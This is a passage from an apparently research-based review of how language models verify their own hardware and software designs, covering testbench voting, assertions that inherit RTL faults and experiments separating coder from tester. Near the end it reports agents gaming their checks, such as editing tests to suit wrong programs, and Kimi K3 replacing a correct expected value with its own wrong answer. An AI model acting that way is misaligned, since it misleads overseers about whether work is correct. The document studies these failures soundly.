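| 8 | 2 | Fourth | 2 | A correct testbench stays |
| 8 | 2 | Fifth | 8 | The model revises a wrong testbench |
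| 2 | 8 | Fifth | 2 | A wrong testbench stays |
| 2 | 8 | Fourth | 8 | The model revises a correct testbench |

The vote accepts good testbenches and exposes bad ones when most designs are right. But if most designs contain the same misreading, the vote accepts a testbench that shares it and counts against a correct one, which could then be changed to match the mistake.

Other systems vote in similar ways. VRank, also covered by Xu and colleagues, simulates many designs from one language model, groups those that give the same outputs and prefers the larger groups. Zhao and colleagues have the language model write five reference models and drop one if it disagrees with the other four, even though it could be the only one that follows the specification. All of these methods assume that correct answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do.

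The outcome of the vote depends on what Eckhardt and Lee call θ, here the share of a model's attempts that misread a given sentence. Voting nearly eliminates occasional misreadings, but it makes common ones more likely to prevail than they were in a single attempt. With 20 separate attempts and a θ of 0.1, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in a million. With a θ of 0.7, it is about 95 percent.

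On average, the vote still helps. Xu and colleagues report a pass rate of 70.13 percent for CorrectBench's testbenches, against 52.18 percent for AutoBench's. A vote can improve a testbench only where most of the designs disagree with it, so many of AutoBench's errors were probably ones the designs didn't share.

Some misreadings recur, though. Kong and colleagues describe two VerilogEval problems, including a branch predictor, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never solved in their system. Because each new attempt produced nearly the same mismatches, they attribute the failures to a stable misreading rather than random error. The evidence is limited, since the system allowed only two repairs per design, but on these problems more designs from the same model would add votes for the wrong answer.

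### Tests written from the specification alone

Kong and colleagues separate the tests from the design more carefully. In their system, VeriRefine, a language model plans the internal tests from the specification alone, without seeing the generated RTL. This removes one source of inherited errors. The plan includes normal and corner cases, a short sequence written out cycle by cycle, and up to 200 cycles of random inputs.

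On VerilogEval, however, the generated tests supply only the inputs. The system compares the design's outputs with those of the benchmark's reference design, which is assumed to be correct. The tests can still miss a case, but they can't contain a wrong expected output caused by the model misreading the specification. VeriRefine's final score of 98.1 percent on VerilogEval therefore doesn't show that a model can check its own reading of a specification.

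Hiding the design from the testbench writer wouldn't have prevented one misreading that the study reports. An RTLLM problem asks for a circuit that detects a pulse, in which the input goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The output should go up in the cycle where the pulse ends, so in the specification's example, the input 01010 produces the output 00101. GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote circuits that raise the output too late. One stored the output in a register, and the other raised it in the state that follows the pulse. A testbench based on the same misreading would have accepted the late output, even if its writer had never seen the design. Copying the specification's example into the testbench would have caught the error.

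VeriRefine addresses this before the model writes any Verilog. The model must first state how each signal behaves and quote the sentence in the specification that justifies each rule. Automatic checks then look for gaps and contradictions. With this step, both models got the pulse detector right on the first attempt. Across RTLLM, Claude's share of correct designs rose from 64 to 82 percent before any repair. The step makes a misreading less likely, which helps even if the same model writes the design and the tests.

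The problem is worse when the specification supports two readings. Another RTLLM problem asks for a circuit that collects eight bits and then signals that its output is valid. The timing of that signal is ambiguous, much like that of the timer's interrupt. The text allows the signal to go high with the eighth bit or one cycle later, but the benchmark accepts only the later timing. In two further RTLLM problems, Kong and colleagues found that the trusted testbench contradicts the specification. One of these testbenches, for a divider, requires a handshake signal that the text never mentions.

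These three problems make up 6 percent of RTLLM. Tan and colleagues counted 7.6 percent of accepted designs on the same benchmark as wrong, and some of those designs may therefore have followed a reasonable reading of a faulty text.

### A generated testbench that found a real bug

Benchmark problems are small, and a testbench for a commercial block can go wrong in many more ways. In *Why Your LLM-Generated Testbench Compiles But Doesn't Verify*, Kumar (2026), a verification architect at the chip company Arm, describes asking a commercial language model for a testbench for a bridge between two on-chip buses, AHB for fast components and APB for simpler peripherals. The testbench was to use UVM, the industry's standard library for such code.

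The model produced about 25 files. An automatic loop fixed 37 compile errors, after which the code compiled but verified nothing. The scoreboard recorded zero checks, and the simulation hung. In one file, the simulated peripheral drove signals that belong to the bridge on the other side of the APB bus. In another, the data arrived in the same cycle as the address, though AHB requires it one cycle later. Kumar counted eight kinds of failure, and the compiler had caught one of them. Experts had to rewrite eight of the files completely.

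The repaired testbench then ran 30 random transfers and exposed a previously unknown race condition. The bridge uses a flag to record that a transfer is waiting. It cleared this flag one cycle too late, so it read the old value and started the transfer again, turning five transfers on one side into six on the other. *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026) appears to describe the same bug, with the same flag and extra transfers, but attributes it to the bridge clearing the flag too early. According to that paper, a handwritten testbench missed the bug because it didn't cover back-to-back transfers to a slow peripheral, while the generated testbench covered them because they were on a structured list of required cases.

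Kumar doesn't say who wrote the bridge's RTL. If a person did, then a model and several experts caught a human mistake, which is useful but doesn't show whether a model catches its own. If the same model wrote the bridge, this would be a rare example of a model's testbench exposing that model's design error, though only after experts had rewritten a third of the files. Either way, the list of required cases and the experts brought in knowledge from outside the model.

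### An experiment that would separate the causes

Measuring the effect of having one model write both the design and the testbench requires a crossed experiment. Several models each write several designs and several testbenches for every specification, each in a new conversation. Researchers use a trusted testbench to identify the wrong designs, then run every model's testbenches on each one. They compare how often wrong designs pass testbenches written by the same model with how often they pass testbenches written by other models.

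With two models, A and B, the shares of wrong designs accepted might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Testbenches by A | Testbenches by B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong designs by A | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong designs by B | 30% | 30% |

Having a different model write the testbench halves the false passes for A's designs but doesn't reduce them for B's, partly because B writes better testbenches. Averaging over the whole table cancels out this difference in testbench quality. On average, models accept 35 percent of their own wrong designs and 25 percent of each other's, so using the same model for both the design and the testbench raises the false-pass rate by ten percentage points.

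The researchers should also run every testbench on a known correct design, because a testbench that rejects everything has no false passes. They should keep the testbenches that reject the correct design. If a testbench accepts a wrong design and rejects the correct one, its expected outputs contain the same error as the wrong design, which suggests a shared misreading. If it accepts both, it didn't test the difference between them. Separating these two groups would distinguish shared misreadings from omissions, which the published false-pass figures combine.

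None of the hardware studies described here made this comparison. Ping and colleagues compared a model's own testbenches with trusted ones, but not with another model's. Zhao and colleagues used a single model throughout. Kong and colleagues used designs from two models, but took the expected outputs on VerilogEval from the benchmark. The experiment would need little computing by the standards of chip design. If three models each wrote five designs and five testbenches for each of the 206 problems in VerilogEval and RTLLM, the experiment would take at most 46,350 simulations of small circuits.

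## Assertions written from the design instead of the specification

To write an assertion, an engineer or a model needs to know the required behaviour and the exact signals and clock cycles in which to express it. The specification describes the behaviour but often leaves out internal signal names and cycle-by-cycle timing. The RTL contains every name and delay, but it may be wrong. If a model also takes the required behaviour from the RTL, its assertions can inherit the RTL's errors.

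Assertions written from the specification alone can also be flawed, because they may use signal names that don't match the design. In *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, Mali and Karfa (2026) had a language model write 20 assertions from the specification of a 4-bit adder. Four of them used a signal called `tmp`, which appears in the specification but not in the RTL. Mismatched names can also make an assertion pass vacuously, which means it checks nothing because the condition that should trigger it never occurs. When Mali and Karfa ran two published generators on a design for the I2C serial bus, 23 percent of the assertions from one and 29 percent from the other were vacuous.

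### A fault copied into an assertion

Suppose the timer's designer has wrongly raised the interrupt at the fifth clock edge, and a model writes an assertion from the RTL. The relevant line is `if (count == PERIOD) irq <= 1;`. The model might produce the first of these two assertions, while the neighbouring block needs the second:

```
// describes the faulty timer
assert property (@(posedge clk)
    $rose(irq) |-> $past(count) == PERIOD);

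// describes the correct timer
assert property (@(posedge clk)
    $rose(irq) |-> $past(count) == PERIOD - 1);
```

`$rose(irq)` is true when the interrupt has just gone from 0 to 1, and `$past(count)` is the counter's value one cycle earlier, which is the value the circuit acted on. The first assertion therefore repeats the faulty line in another notation. It holds on the faulty timer for every value of PERIOD and would fail on a correct one. Clarifying the ambiguous sentence in the specification wouldn't help, because the model never read it. Even the correct assertion takes the name `count` from the RTL.

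Mali and Karfa tried this with a faulty version of their adder. For each pair of bits A and B and an incoming carry C, the circuit should pass on a carry when at least two of the three are 1:

(A & B) | (B & C) | (A & C).

The faulty version combines the last two terms with AND instead of OR:

(A & B) | ((B & C) & (A & C)).

The second half is now 1 only when A, B and C are all 1, and A & B is already 1 in that case. The whole expression reduces to A & B, so a carry arriving from the right has no effect on the carry out, and the adder computes 3 + 1 as 0.

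A language model wrote 14 assertions from the faulty RTL, and JasperGold, a commercial formal tool, could prove only five of them on the correct adder. Up to nine may therefore contain the fault. But Mali and Karfa don't report how many of the nine pass on the faulty adder, and any that fail on both versions are wrong for some other reason.

### Before or after the RTL exists

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) sorts assertion generators by whether they work before or after the RTL exists. Pre-RTL methods work mainly from the specification, so they are more independent of the designer's errors, but they struggle to turn general requirements into named signals and exact cycles. Post-RTL methods produce assertions that are easier to run but may reproduce the design's mistakes. Of the 19 methods in the survey's main table, 13 are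 post-RTL.

Assertions written before the RTL still miss most bugs. In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave six models the specifications of 83 open-source designs and ran the resulting assertions on versions of the designs with deliberately added faults. The best single-run result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, whose assertions caught 11.69 percent of the faults.

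One reason assertions are written from the design is that a specification usually describes the design as a whole, while many bugs are inside modules it never mentions. *DeepAssert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to infer the missing module specifications. The model first extracts from the RTL which modules use which others, each module's inputs and outputs, and how signals pass between them. A second step combines this with the top-level specification to work out what each module is supposed to do, without looking at the code inside it. The system then lists conditions with their expected results and turns these into assertions.

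Wang and colleagues tested DeepAssert with GPT-4o on four designs. JasperGold proved 62 of DeepAssert's 103 assertions on the correct RTL. The researchers then seeded faults into three of the designs and tested two earlier pre-RTL generators, AssertLLM and Spec2Assertion, with and without DeepAssert's assertions. Their charts show that adding these assertions improved bug detection, and they report that the earlier generators often caught few faults and sometimes none. In one example, a seeded fault in a module of a hashing circuit triggered DeepAssert's assertion after two clock cycles and a top-level assertion after ten.

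The results support using DeepAssert to write assertions for individual modules, but they hardly test whether it avoids inheriting errors from the design. In the experiments, DeepAssert extracted its information from correct RTL, so any implementation details that reached the assertions were correct and could only have helped. The separation from the RTL is also incomplete as described, since the formulas for the last two steps still list the RTL as an input. DeepAssert assumes that the modules' inputs and outputs are right. If the designer has swapped two connections between modules, DeepAssert may well infer a specification that includes the swap.

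### When the model contradicts the code

A model that reads faulty RTL doesn't always copy the fault into its assertions. In *Using LLMs to Facilitate Formal Verification of RTL*, Orenes-Vera, Martonosi and Wentzlaff (2023) gave GPT-4 the RTL and a set of rules for writing assertions, but no specification. They report that GPT-4 could write correct assertions for faulty designs.

Orenes-Vera and colleagues' main example is CVA6, an open-source processor. Its page-table walker, which translates the memory addresses that programs use into physical ones, had contained a bug that an earlier assertion generator, AutoSVA, missed. GPT-4 had written 80 assertions in six batches by the time one exposed the bug. That assertion, which required the walker to stay in its waiting state until data arrived, failed on the old RTL. The formal tool proved it after they applied the fix.

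*LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification* (Liu, Lu and colleagues) describes the flaws found in this work as previously unknown, but the CVA6 developers had already fixed the walker bug. Orenes-Vera and colleagues knew about it and kept generating assertions until one caught it. They also told GPT-4 to write assertions about when the design's state machines change or keep their state, which is where this bug was. An engineer who doesn't know of any bug would have to check every failing assertion to find the one that matters.

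In a smaller experiment in the same paper, GPT-4 wrote both the design and the assertions. It first wrote a queue from a specification of about 50 words, then wrote 11 assertions from that RTL. Five failed because the assertions were wrong, but one correct assertion failed because the queue was wrong, which shows that an assertion a model writes from its own design can still catch an error in it.

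The model's general knowledge of how such circuits normally behave probably explains part of this, because it can act as a second, unwritten specification. A language model writes what is likely given both its prompt and its training data. The training data contains many circuits that wait for a response, and nearly all of them keep waiting until it comes. If one line of the RTL breaks this pattern, the model may still be more likely to write the usual assertion than one that describes the odd line.

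Orenes-Vera and colleagues' own explanation is GPT-4's "creativity". It writes many slight variations of the same assertion, so some are wrong even for correct RTL and some are correct even for faulty RTL. Both explanations could be true. To check whether GPT-4 was relying on names, they renamed a queue "modul" and then "multiplier", and found no significant difference in the assertions. GPT-4 may have recognised the queue by its structure. But the renamed queue worked correctly, so the test doesn't show what GPT-4 does when its general knowledge conflicts with the code.

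This protection works only when the design breaks a convention. No convention determines whether the timer's interrupt belongs at the fourth or the fifth edge, so a model that reads the faulty timer has little reason to doubt it. General expectations can also be wrong. GPT-4 once asserted that the queue had to be empty if the receiver of its data wasn't ready, although the receiver can be busy at any time. Orenes-Vera and colleagues warn that assertions "may have the same bug as the RTL", and tell engineers to review passing assertions as well as failing ones.

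Automatically rewriting failing assertions can remove the ones that expose bugs. *Will AI mess my RTL?* (Homs, Palomar and colleagues, 2026), which Orenes-Vera co-wrote, describes a tool that uses such rewriting to create a snapshot of what a design does now, for checking later changes. The tool assumes that the current RTL is correct and has a model rewrite each failing assertion up to five times until a formal verification tool can prove it. The snapshot caught an error that Claude Sonnet 4 introduced while reorganising a module. Homs and colleagues make clear that it doesn't verify the original RTL. On the old page-table walker, the tool would have tried to rewrite the one assertion that exposed the bug.

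Assertions can also end up reflecting the design in a flow that starts from the specification. Mali and Karfa advise against ever using the RTL's functionality to generate assertions, but they also recommend a loop in which a model revises failing assertions using counterexamples from the RTL. A counterexample records what the RTL does, so the loop can bring the design's behaviour into the assertions.

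### Names from the RTL, behaviour from the specification

A common compromise is to take signal names and other implementation details from the RTL, but the required behaviour only from the specification. Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, built a system around this rule to look for bugs that an existing testbench misses. One instance of Claude Opus 5.5, which doesn't see the RTL, has to compare the specification with the signals recorded during a passing simulation and list any behaviour that doesn't match. They avoided asking it whether the behaviour was legal, because that question encourages the model to find a reading of the specification that excuses the behaviour.

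A second instance turns the reported mismatches into assertions. It sees the specification and an excerpt of the RTL, with comments removed, that contains the logic behind the suspicious signals. It may take names, connections between signals and enabling conditions (which limit when a requirement applies) from the excerpt, and it must record what it took and why that doesn't contradict the specification. The permitted items don't include timing, and some of the assertions required tighter timing than the RTL has, so Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues want to supply timing next without exposing the logic.

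The test covered four OpenTitan blocks with 68 seeded faults that the blocks' own testbenches had missed. For 41 of these faults, the system produced an assertion that failed on the faulty RTL and that JasperGold proved, non-vacuously, on the original. A version given only the specification and the signal declarations did this for 11. The difference can't be attributed to the RTL excerpt alone, because the second version also lacked the simulation records and wrote one set of assertions per block instead of one per fault.

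Of the 167 assertions, 86 failed on the original RTL, and these are better evidence that the rule held. Many followed a documented requirement that OpenTitan's RTL doesn't implement. For example, according to a pattern generator's documentation, disabling a channel resets it, but the RTL can keep the channel running. All 31 failing assertions for that block followed the documentation. The model therefore followed the specification where the code contradicted it, though the first instance had already pointed out the contradiction.

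Wu and colleagues tested what happens without such a warning. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the specification and RTL containing five seeded faults, then compared the resulting assertions with those it wrote from correct RTL. On some designs, including a cipher and a signal-processing circuit, the assertions written from faulty RTL caught more of the faults. Wu and colleagues think the mismatch with the specification helped the model identify what to check. On two larger designs, a microcontroller and a coprocessor, the assertions written from faulty RTL caught far fewer. They suggest that the model can be misled into following the incorrect code, but they didn't count the assertions that did.

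### Detecting a leak with seeded faults

Seeded faults work well for studying inherited errors, because an assertion can copy a fault from the RTL no matter who put it there. A researcher seeds a fault into a correct design, has the model write assertions from the specification and the faulty RTL, and runs each assertion on both versions. Seeded faults reveal little about shared misreadings.

| On the correct RTL | On the faulty RTL | What it suggests |
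|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The assertion catches the fault |
| Fails | Passes | The assertion may have inherited the fault |
| Passes | Passes | The assertion doesn't test the changed behaviour |
| Fails | Fails | The assertion is wrong, or the original RTL contradicts the specification |

The researcher can measure the leak by removing vacuous passes and counting the assertions that fail on the correct RTL but pass on the faulty RTL. A few assertions might do this by chance, so the experiment needs a control in which the same model writes assertions from the specification and the correct RTL. If significantly more of the assertions written from the faulty RTL show this pattern, the model is taking the required behaviour from the code. Repeating the test with only names and declarations from the RTL would show how much of the leak comes from the logic.

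Some of the faults should break a widely known convention, such as waiting for a response, and others should change something that only this design's specification settles, such as the edge at which the timer raises its interrupt. If general knowledge protects against inherited errors, the assertions should inherit faults from the second group more often.

The published studies come close to this count but don't report it. Mali and Karfa report results only for the correct adder. Wu and colleagues discard every assertion that fails on the correct RTL before they look for faults, including any that inherited an error from the design. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues ran their assertions on both the original and the faulty RTL, but they grouped together all 86 that failed on the original. Sorting those 86 by whether they pass on the faulty RTL would give a first estimate of how often design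 errors carry over into assertions, without any new experiment.

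## Two software experiments on agents that test their own code

None of the hardware studies so far compares the tests an agent writes for its own design with tests the same model writes in a separate conversation, or counts how often a wrong design and its tests share an error. Two studies from late 2026 measured both for Python programs and are the best available substitute. They are an imperfect substitute because Python functions have no clock edges for an agent to misread, but the agents go through the same loop of writing, testing and repairing as those that design hardware.

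In the first study, Sion and April examined *context separation*, in which the agent that writes the tests doesn't see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. They adapted the idea from IEEE 1012, a verification standard. They also tried *model diversity*, in which another developer's model writes the tests. In the second study, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) collected wrong programs that agents had submitted and classified what had gone wrong with the agents' own checks.

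### Three services and 46 seeded faults

Sion and April used three small services, each a Python class that answers web-style requests. One stores documents and takes payments, one books rooms and one lends out equipment. Each has a specification of ten requirements, a correct reference program, a few visible tests and a larger hidden test suite. Sion and April wrote the document service themselves and had two outside models, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, write the other two, including the faults.

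The 46 seeded faults are single local edits to the reference programs, 14 in the documents service, 17 in room booking and 15 in equipment loans. Every faulty program passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones.

The builder, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to fix whatever failed. A verifier with a fresh context then wrote more tests. In the specification-first phase, it saw the specification and the name of the class, but no code. In the code-aware phase, it could also read the builder's program. It then received up to six slightly altered copies of the program, all of which had passed its tests, and could add tests to catch them.

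When the builder's program failed one of these tests, the builder received the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement it broke, but never saw the test. Sion and April hid the tests to stop the builder from fitting its program to them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) and *Building to the Test* (2026) report that agents under pressure to pass visible tests often satisfy them without meeting the intent behind them. The problem tends to be worse for larger programs and weaker models, but it also occurs with the strongest models.

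The verifier was either OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or another instance of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sion and April ran every arrangement five times on each service, then ran all the tests on the 46 faulty programs. They ignored tests that failed on the correct reference program.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
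| Same model, specification-first phase only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, code-aware phase only | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

### What the fresh context caught

Sion and April registered two hypotheses before the main runs. The first was that the same-model verifier, using both phases, would detect more faults than the builder's own tests. For each fault, they compared how often the verifier and the builder's tests caught it over the five runs. The verifier and the builder's tests tied on 34 faults. Of the other 12, the verifier did better on 11 and the builder's tests on one. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 times in 1,000 (p = 0.006, after a correction for testing two hypotheses).

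The verifier also did better on faults that the researchers hadn't chosen. On the two services written by outside models, it did better than the builder on seven faults and worse on none, but all seven were in room booking. On equipment loans, every arrangement that used Claude caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, so a verifier had almost no room to improve on the builder.

The faults that made the difference all involved a subtle interaction that the builder had implemented correctly but hadn't tested. In the documents service, for example, a client can attach a label called an idempotency key to a payment, so that retrying the payment doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification ties the key to the user. One seeded fault tied it to the login session instead, and another did the same to the markers that keep a user's place in a long list of results. The builder's tests caught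 these two faults in 0 of 10 chances, compared with 6 of 10 for the same-model verifier.

These are shared omissions, like the circle of radius zero that the chip designer never thought to test. They matter even though the builder's program was right, because a later edit could break the untested behaviour without causing any test to fail.

The study can't show whether a fresh context catches a shared misreading, because the builder never misread anything that the hidden tests could detect. Its programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs (three services, five runs each). The seeded faults can't answer the question either, since they didn't come from the builder's reading of the specification. An earlier pilot on 20 short programming problems had a similar result. The builder solved 19, and the hidden tests for the remaining one required behaviour that its specification didn't settle.

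It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the fresh context. With both phases, the same-model verifier typically used 126,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) on top of the builder's work, and it saw faults that its tests had missed. The specification-first phase alone is a fairer comparison because it gave the verifier no such hints, but it still used 67,000 extra tokens. A builder told to use that many tokens on a second round of tests, in its original conversation, might have caught some of the same faults.

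### When the code is wrong

On its own, the code-aware phase caught more faults than the specification-first phase. But the code in this experiment was always correct, so reading it was unlikely to mislead the verifier. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a verifier should read code that may be wrong.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often a model's tests detect faults in code that the same model wrote. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions to each problem in three Python benchmarks. For each problem, the researchers kept the wrong solution that was hardest for the benchmark's tests to detect, and left out faults that were easy to find. They then had the same model write tests. Tests written in the conversation that contained the faulty program detected about 14 percent of the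 faults, while tests written in a new conversation with only the task description detected 25 percent.

A fresh conversation didn't help much if it included the faulty code. Adding the code to the task description lowered the models' detection rate by 13.2 percentage points on average, to within two points of their rate from the code alone. Asking them to reason first, or to check their tests afterwards, didn't bring the rate back to what it was without the code.

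The tests written from the description alone often exercised the faulty behaviour less, yet they detected more faults. Seeing the code therefore probably distorted the tests' expected results rather than their choice of inputs, as would happen if the tests had copied the code's errors. Context separation prevents this if it withholds the code, as well as the conversation, from the agent writing the tests.

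Even so, the tests written in a fresh context missed three quarters of the faults. That figure is pessimistic because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept hard faults, and some of the misses must be omissions. But a fresh context gives the same model another attempt, with the same chance of misreading each awkward sentence (Eckhardt and Lee's θ). *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding agents, where repeated runs of one model often arrived at the same wrong fix.

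### A verifier from another developer

The second registered hypothesis was that the two verifiers would differ, with no prediction about which would do better. The same-model verifier did better on 13 faults, GPT-5.5 on none, and they tied on 33 (p = 0.0005). On average, GPT-5.5's tests caught no more faults than the builder's own.

The result is clear for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 on these services, but it is poor evidence against model diversity. Sion and April compared a single pair of models, so we can't tell a difference between developers from a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 also used about 70,000 tokens, while the same-model verifier used 126,000.

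Even models that write good code vary widely in how well they write tests. Of the 15 models that Hamdi and colleagues tried, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 most often wrote a correct program in a single attempt, at 87.1 percent. But only 49.9 percent of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected all the faulty ones, compared with 82.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The main argument for model diversity is that another model may not share the builder's misreadings. This builder had none, so the experiment could not test whether GPT-5.5 had that advantage. That question calls for general measurements of how often models make the same mistakes.

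### Open questions and false alarms

Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the specification of the documents service. One was whether to ignore case in letters outside the basic English alphabet too. The same-model verifier raised this in 4 of 5 runs when it worked only from the specification, and in 3 of 5 when it used both phases. It also asked whether an idempotency key may be empty, in 3 of 5 specification-only runs and all 5 two-phase runs. The builder, GPT-5.5 and the verifier that had the code from the start never raised either point. Perhaps a reader who has the code finds an answer there and doesn't notice that there was a question.

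For a chip, this might be worth as much as the extra faults caught. A verifier that asked which clock edge the timer's specification meant would send the sentence back to the architect before anyone ran a simulation. However, none of the verifiers asked whether an administrator may read all documents.

Some of the verifiers' tests were also wrong. At first, 7 to 11 percent failed on the correct reference programs, but most of these failures came from a defect in the researchers' own harness, the software that runs the tests. Python's pytest library lets a programmer write one test function and run it with several sets of arguments. The harness called every function without arguments, so tests written this way crashed on every program, correct or not. They made up 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. A builder exposed the defect when it refused to change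 its program and explained that the verifier's tests had been called without their arguments.

The defect had lowered the verifiers' scores, because the scoring ignored tests that failed on the reference program, and these included valid tests. Sion and April kept the registered results and, as an exploratory check, reran the same tests with their arguments. Out of 230 chances to catch a fault (46 faults in each of five runs), the same-model verifier caught 221 instead of 220, and GPT-5.5 caught 200 instead of 197. The builder stayed at 196. The first comparison became 11 faults to none and the second 10 to none, so both conclusions held.

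After the correction, between 0.7 and 2.3 percent of the verifiers' tests were wrong, mostly because they required behaviour that the specification leaves open. Even these low rates matter when a release depends on many tests. If each of 100 tests had an independent 0.7 percent chance of being wrong, at least one would be wrong about half the time. In the rescored results, a rule that blocks a release whenever any test fails would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs with the same-model verifier and both phases. It would have blocked none with GPT-5.5, even though more of GPT-5.5's tests were wrong.

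Checks written from a specification did worse in *SpecGuardBench* (2026), a benchmark of 291 tasks. The four agents in its main comparison missed a violation of the specification on 18 to 35 percent of the tasks and rejected a correct program on 15 to 27 percent. These figures are per task, so they aren't directly comparable with the share of individual tests that were wrong.

### Wrong programs that passed their own tests

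Finite-element analysis calculates how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. Hamdi and colleagues set 17 finite-element programming tasks. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two agent systems, for a total of 1,020 attempts. The agents could run their code, test it and revise it before submitting. The researchers then compared the submitted programs with correct ones on inputs that the agents hadn't seen. In 94 attempts the agent submitted nothing, nearly always because it had used up its tokens. Of the 926 submitted programs, 249 were wrong.

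The researchers labeled these 249 cases by what was wrong with the agent's checks, and a case could have several labels. They labeled 71 cases (28.5 percent) "non-independent verification", meaning that the program and the calculation behind its expected results shared an error or an untested assumption. This label covers both shared misreadings and inherited errors, which the published counts don't separate.

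Three language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) each labelled every attempt from its full record, using definitions that the researchers had developed by reading more than 20 failed attempts and running pilot judgments. The three models chose identical sets of labels in 104 cases. A fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, decided the other 145 and could add or remove labels regardless of what the majority had chosen.

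The first three judges agreed fairly well on non-independent verification, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.731 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). But they used the label in only 23.4 percent of their individual judgments, equivalent to about 58 cases, so the final figure of 71 is partly due to GPT-6 Astra. Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have misclassified some cases.

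| Model | Wrong submissions | Non-independent verification | Share of wrong submissions | Share of all 170 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 7 | 36.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 7 | 26.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68 | 11 | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 37 | 16 | 43.2% | 9.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 | 13 | 32.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59 | 17 | 28.8% | 10.0% |

The models' ranking depends on the denominator. Claude Opus 5 has the second-highest share among wrong submissions because it submitted so few wrong programs. Its share of all attempts is tied with GPT-5.6 Sol's for the lowest. The 71 cases make up 7.7 percent of the programs submitted by all six models.

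In one of these cases, Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, had to write a program to calculate the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms. It misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same misinterpretation to work out the expected results for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five outside checks.

An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a metal bar has a stiffness E of 200 gigapascals and a hardening modulus H of 50. H describes how fast the stress rises with *permanent* strain, the part of the stretch that remains after unloading. Once the bar has started to deform permanently, the stress rises with total strain at a rate of

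EH / (E + H) = 40 gigapascals.

Stretching the bar by another 0.1 percent should therefore add 40 megapascals of stress. A model that takes H to be the rate at which stress rises with total strain will calculate 50. If it also writes 50 into the test, the program will pass because the test repeats its mistake, as happened with the timer that raised its interrupt at the fifth edge.

Even in this study, omissions were more common than shared errors. In 73.1 percent of the 249 cases, the agent had tested too few kinds of input or output. In 70.3 percent, it had relied on general properties, such as matrix symmetry, that a wrong program can also satisfy. In another 12 percent, the agent had changed a test, or its reading of the result, to suit the program. Kimi K3 once replaced the correct expected value for a stress with a calculation that reproduced its own wrong answer.

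### Separating the coder from the tester

These failures led Hamdi and colleagues to try context separation and model diversity together. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra took turns as coder and tester. The tester had the task description and could run a compiled version of the program, but it didn't have the source code or the coder's conversation. It kept its tests from one version of the program to the next, and only the tester could approve a submission.

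With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, 92.9 percent of 85 attempts succeeded. With the roles reversed, 88.2 percent did. When each model worked alone, writing programs in one pass without running them, Astra succeeded in 82.4 percent of attempts and Fable in 87.1 percent. Fable's gain is one extra success in 85. Astra's is larger, but some of it may come from being able to run and revise the code. The researchers didn't test either model alone with that ability, so they can't separate its effect from that of having a tester.

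In one attempt, the tester did catch an error that the coder's own check had missed. Fable's first program for a task about rubber-like materials matched the exact solution for uniform stretching almost perfectly. Astra tried other loads and shapes and found a series of failures. In one test, it moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should move the inside equally, but a point inside ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and fixed it. Astra's test didn't require solving the original problem again, just as a division can be checked by multiplying.

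### Why the two studies differ

Sion and April saw no shared misreadings in 15 programs, while Hamdi and colleagues found up to 71, some of which may be inherited errors. These results conflict less than they seem to, because even if 7.7 percent of programs had a shared error, a study of 15 would find none about 30 percent of the time, assuming the programs fail independently. Sion and April's result is therefore weak evidence that shared misreadings are rare.

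Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference in correctness. About 27 percent of the finite-element submissions were wrong, and at that rate 15 correct programs in a row would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

Difficulty is the most obvious reason. The finite-element tasks require physics and numerical methods, and on one of them 15 models wrote only four correct programs in 75 single-pass attempts. Ordinary software can be hard enough too. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents extend features in real code repositories over several stages. Only 52.7 percent of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour.

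Wang and colleagues excluded cases where the agent was building on errors from an earlier stage or had tested only part of what the specification asked for. That left 239 false passes, and they attributed 54.4 percent of these to wrong logic or a misread specification.

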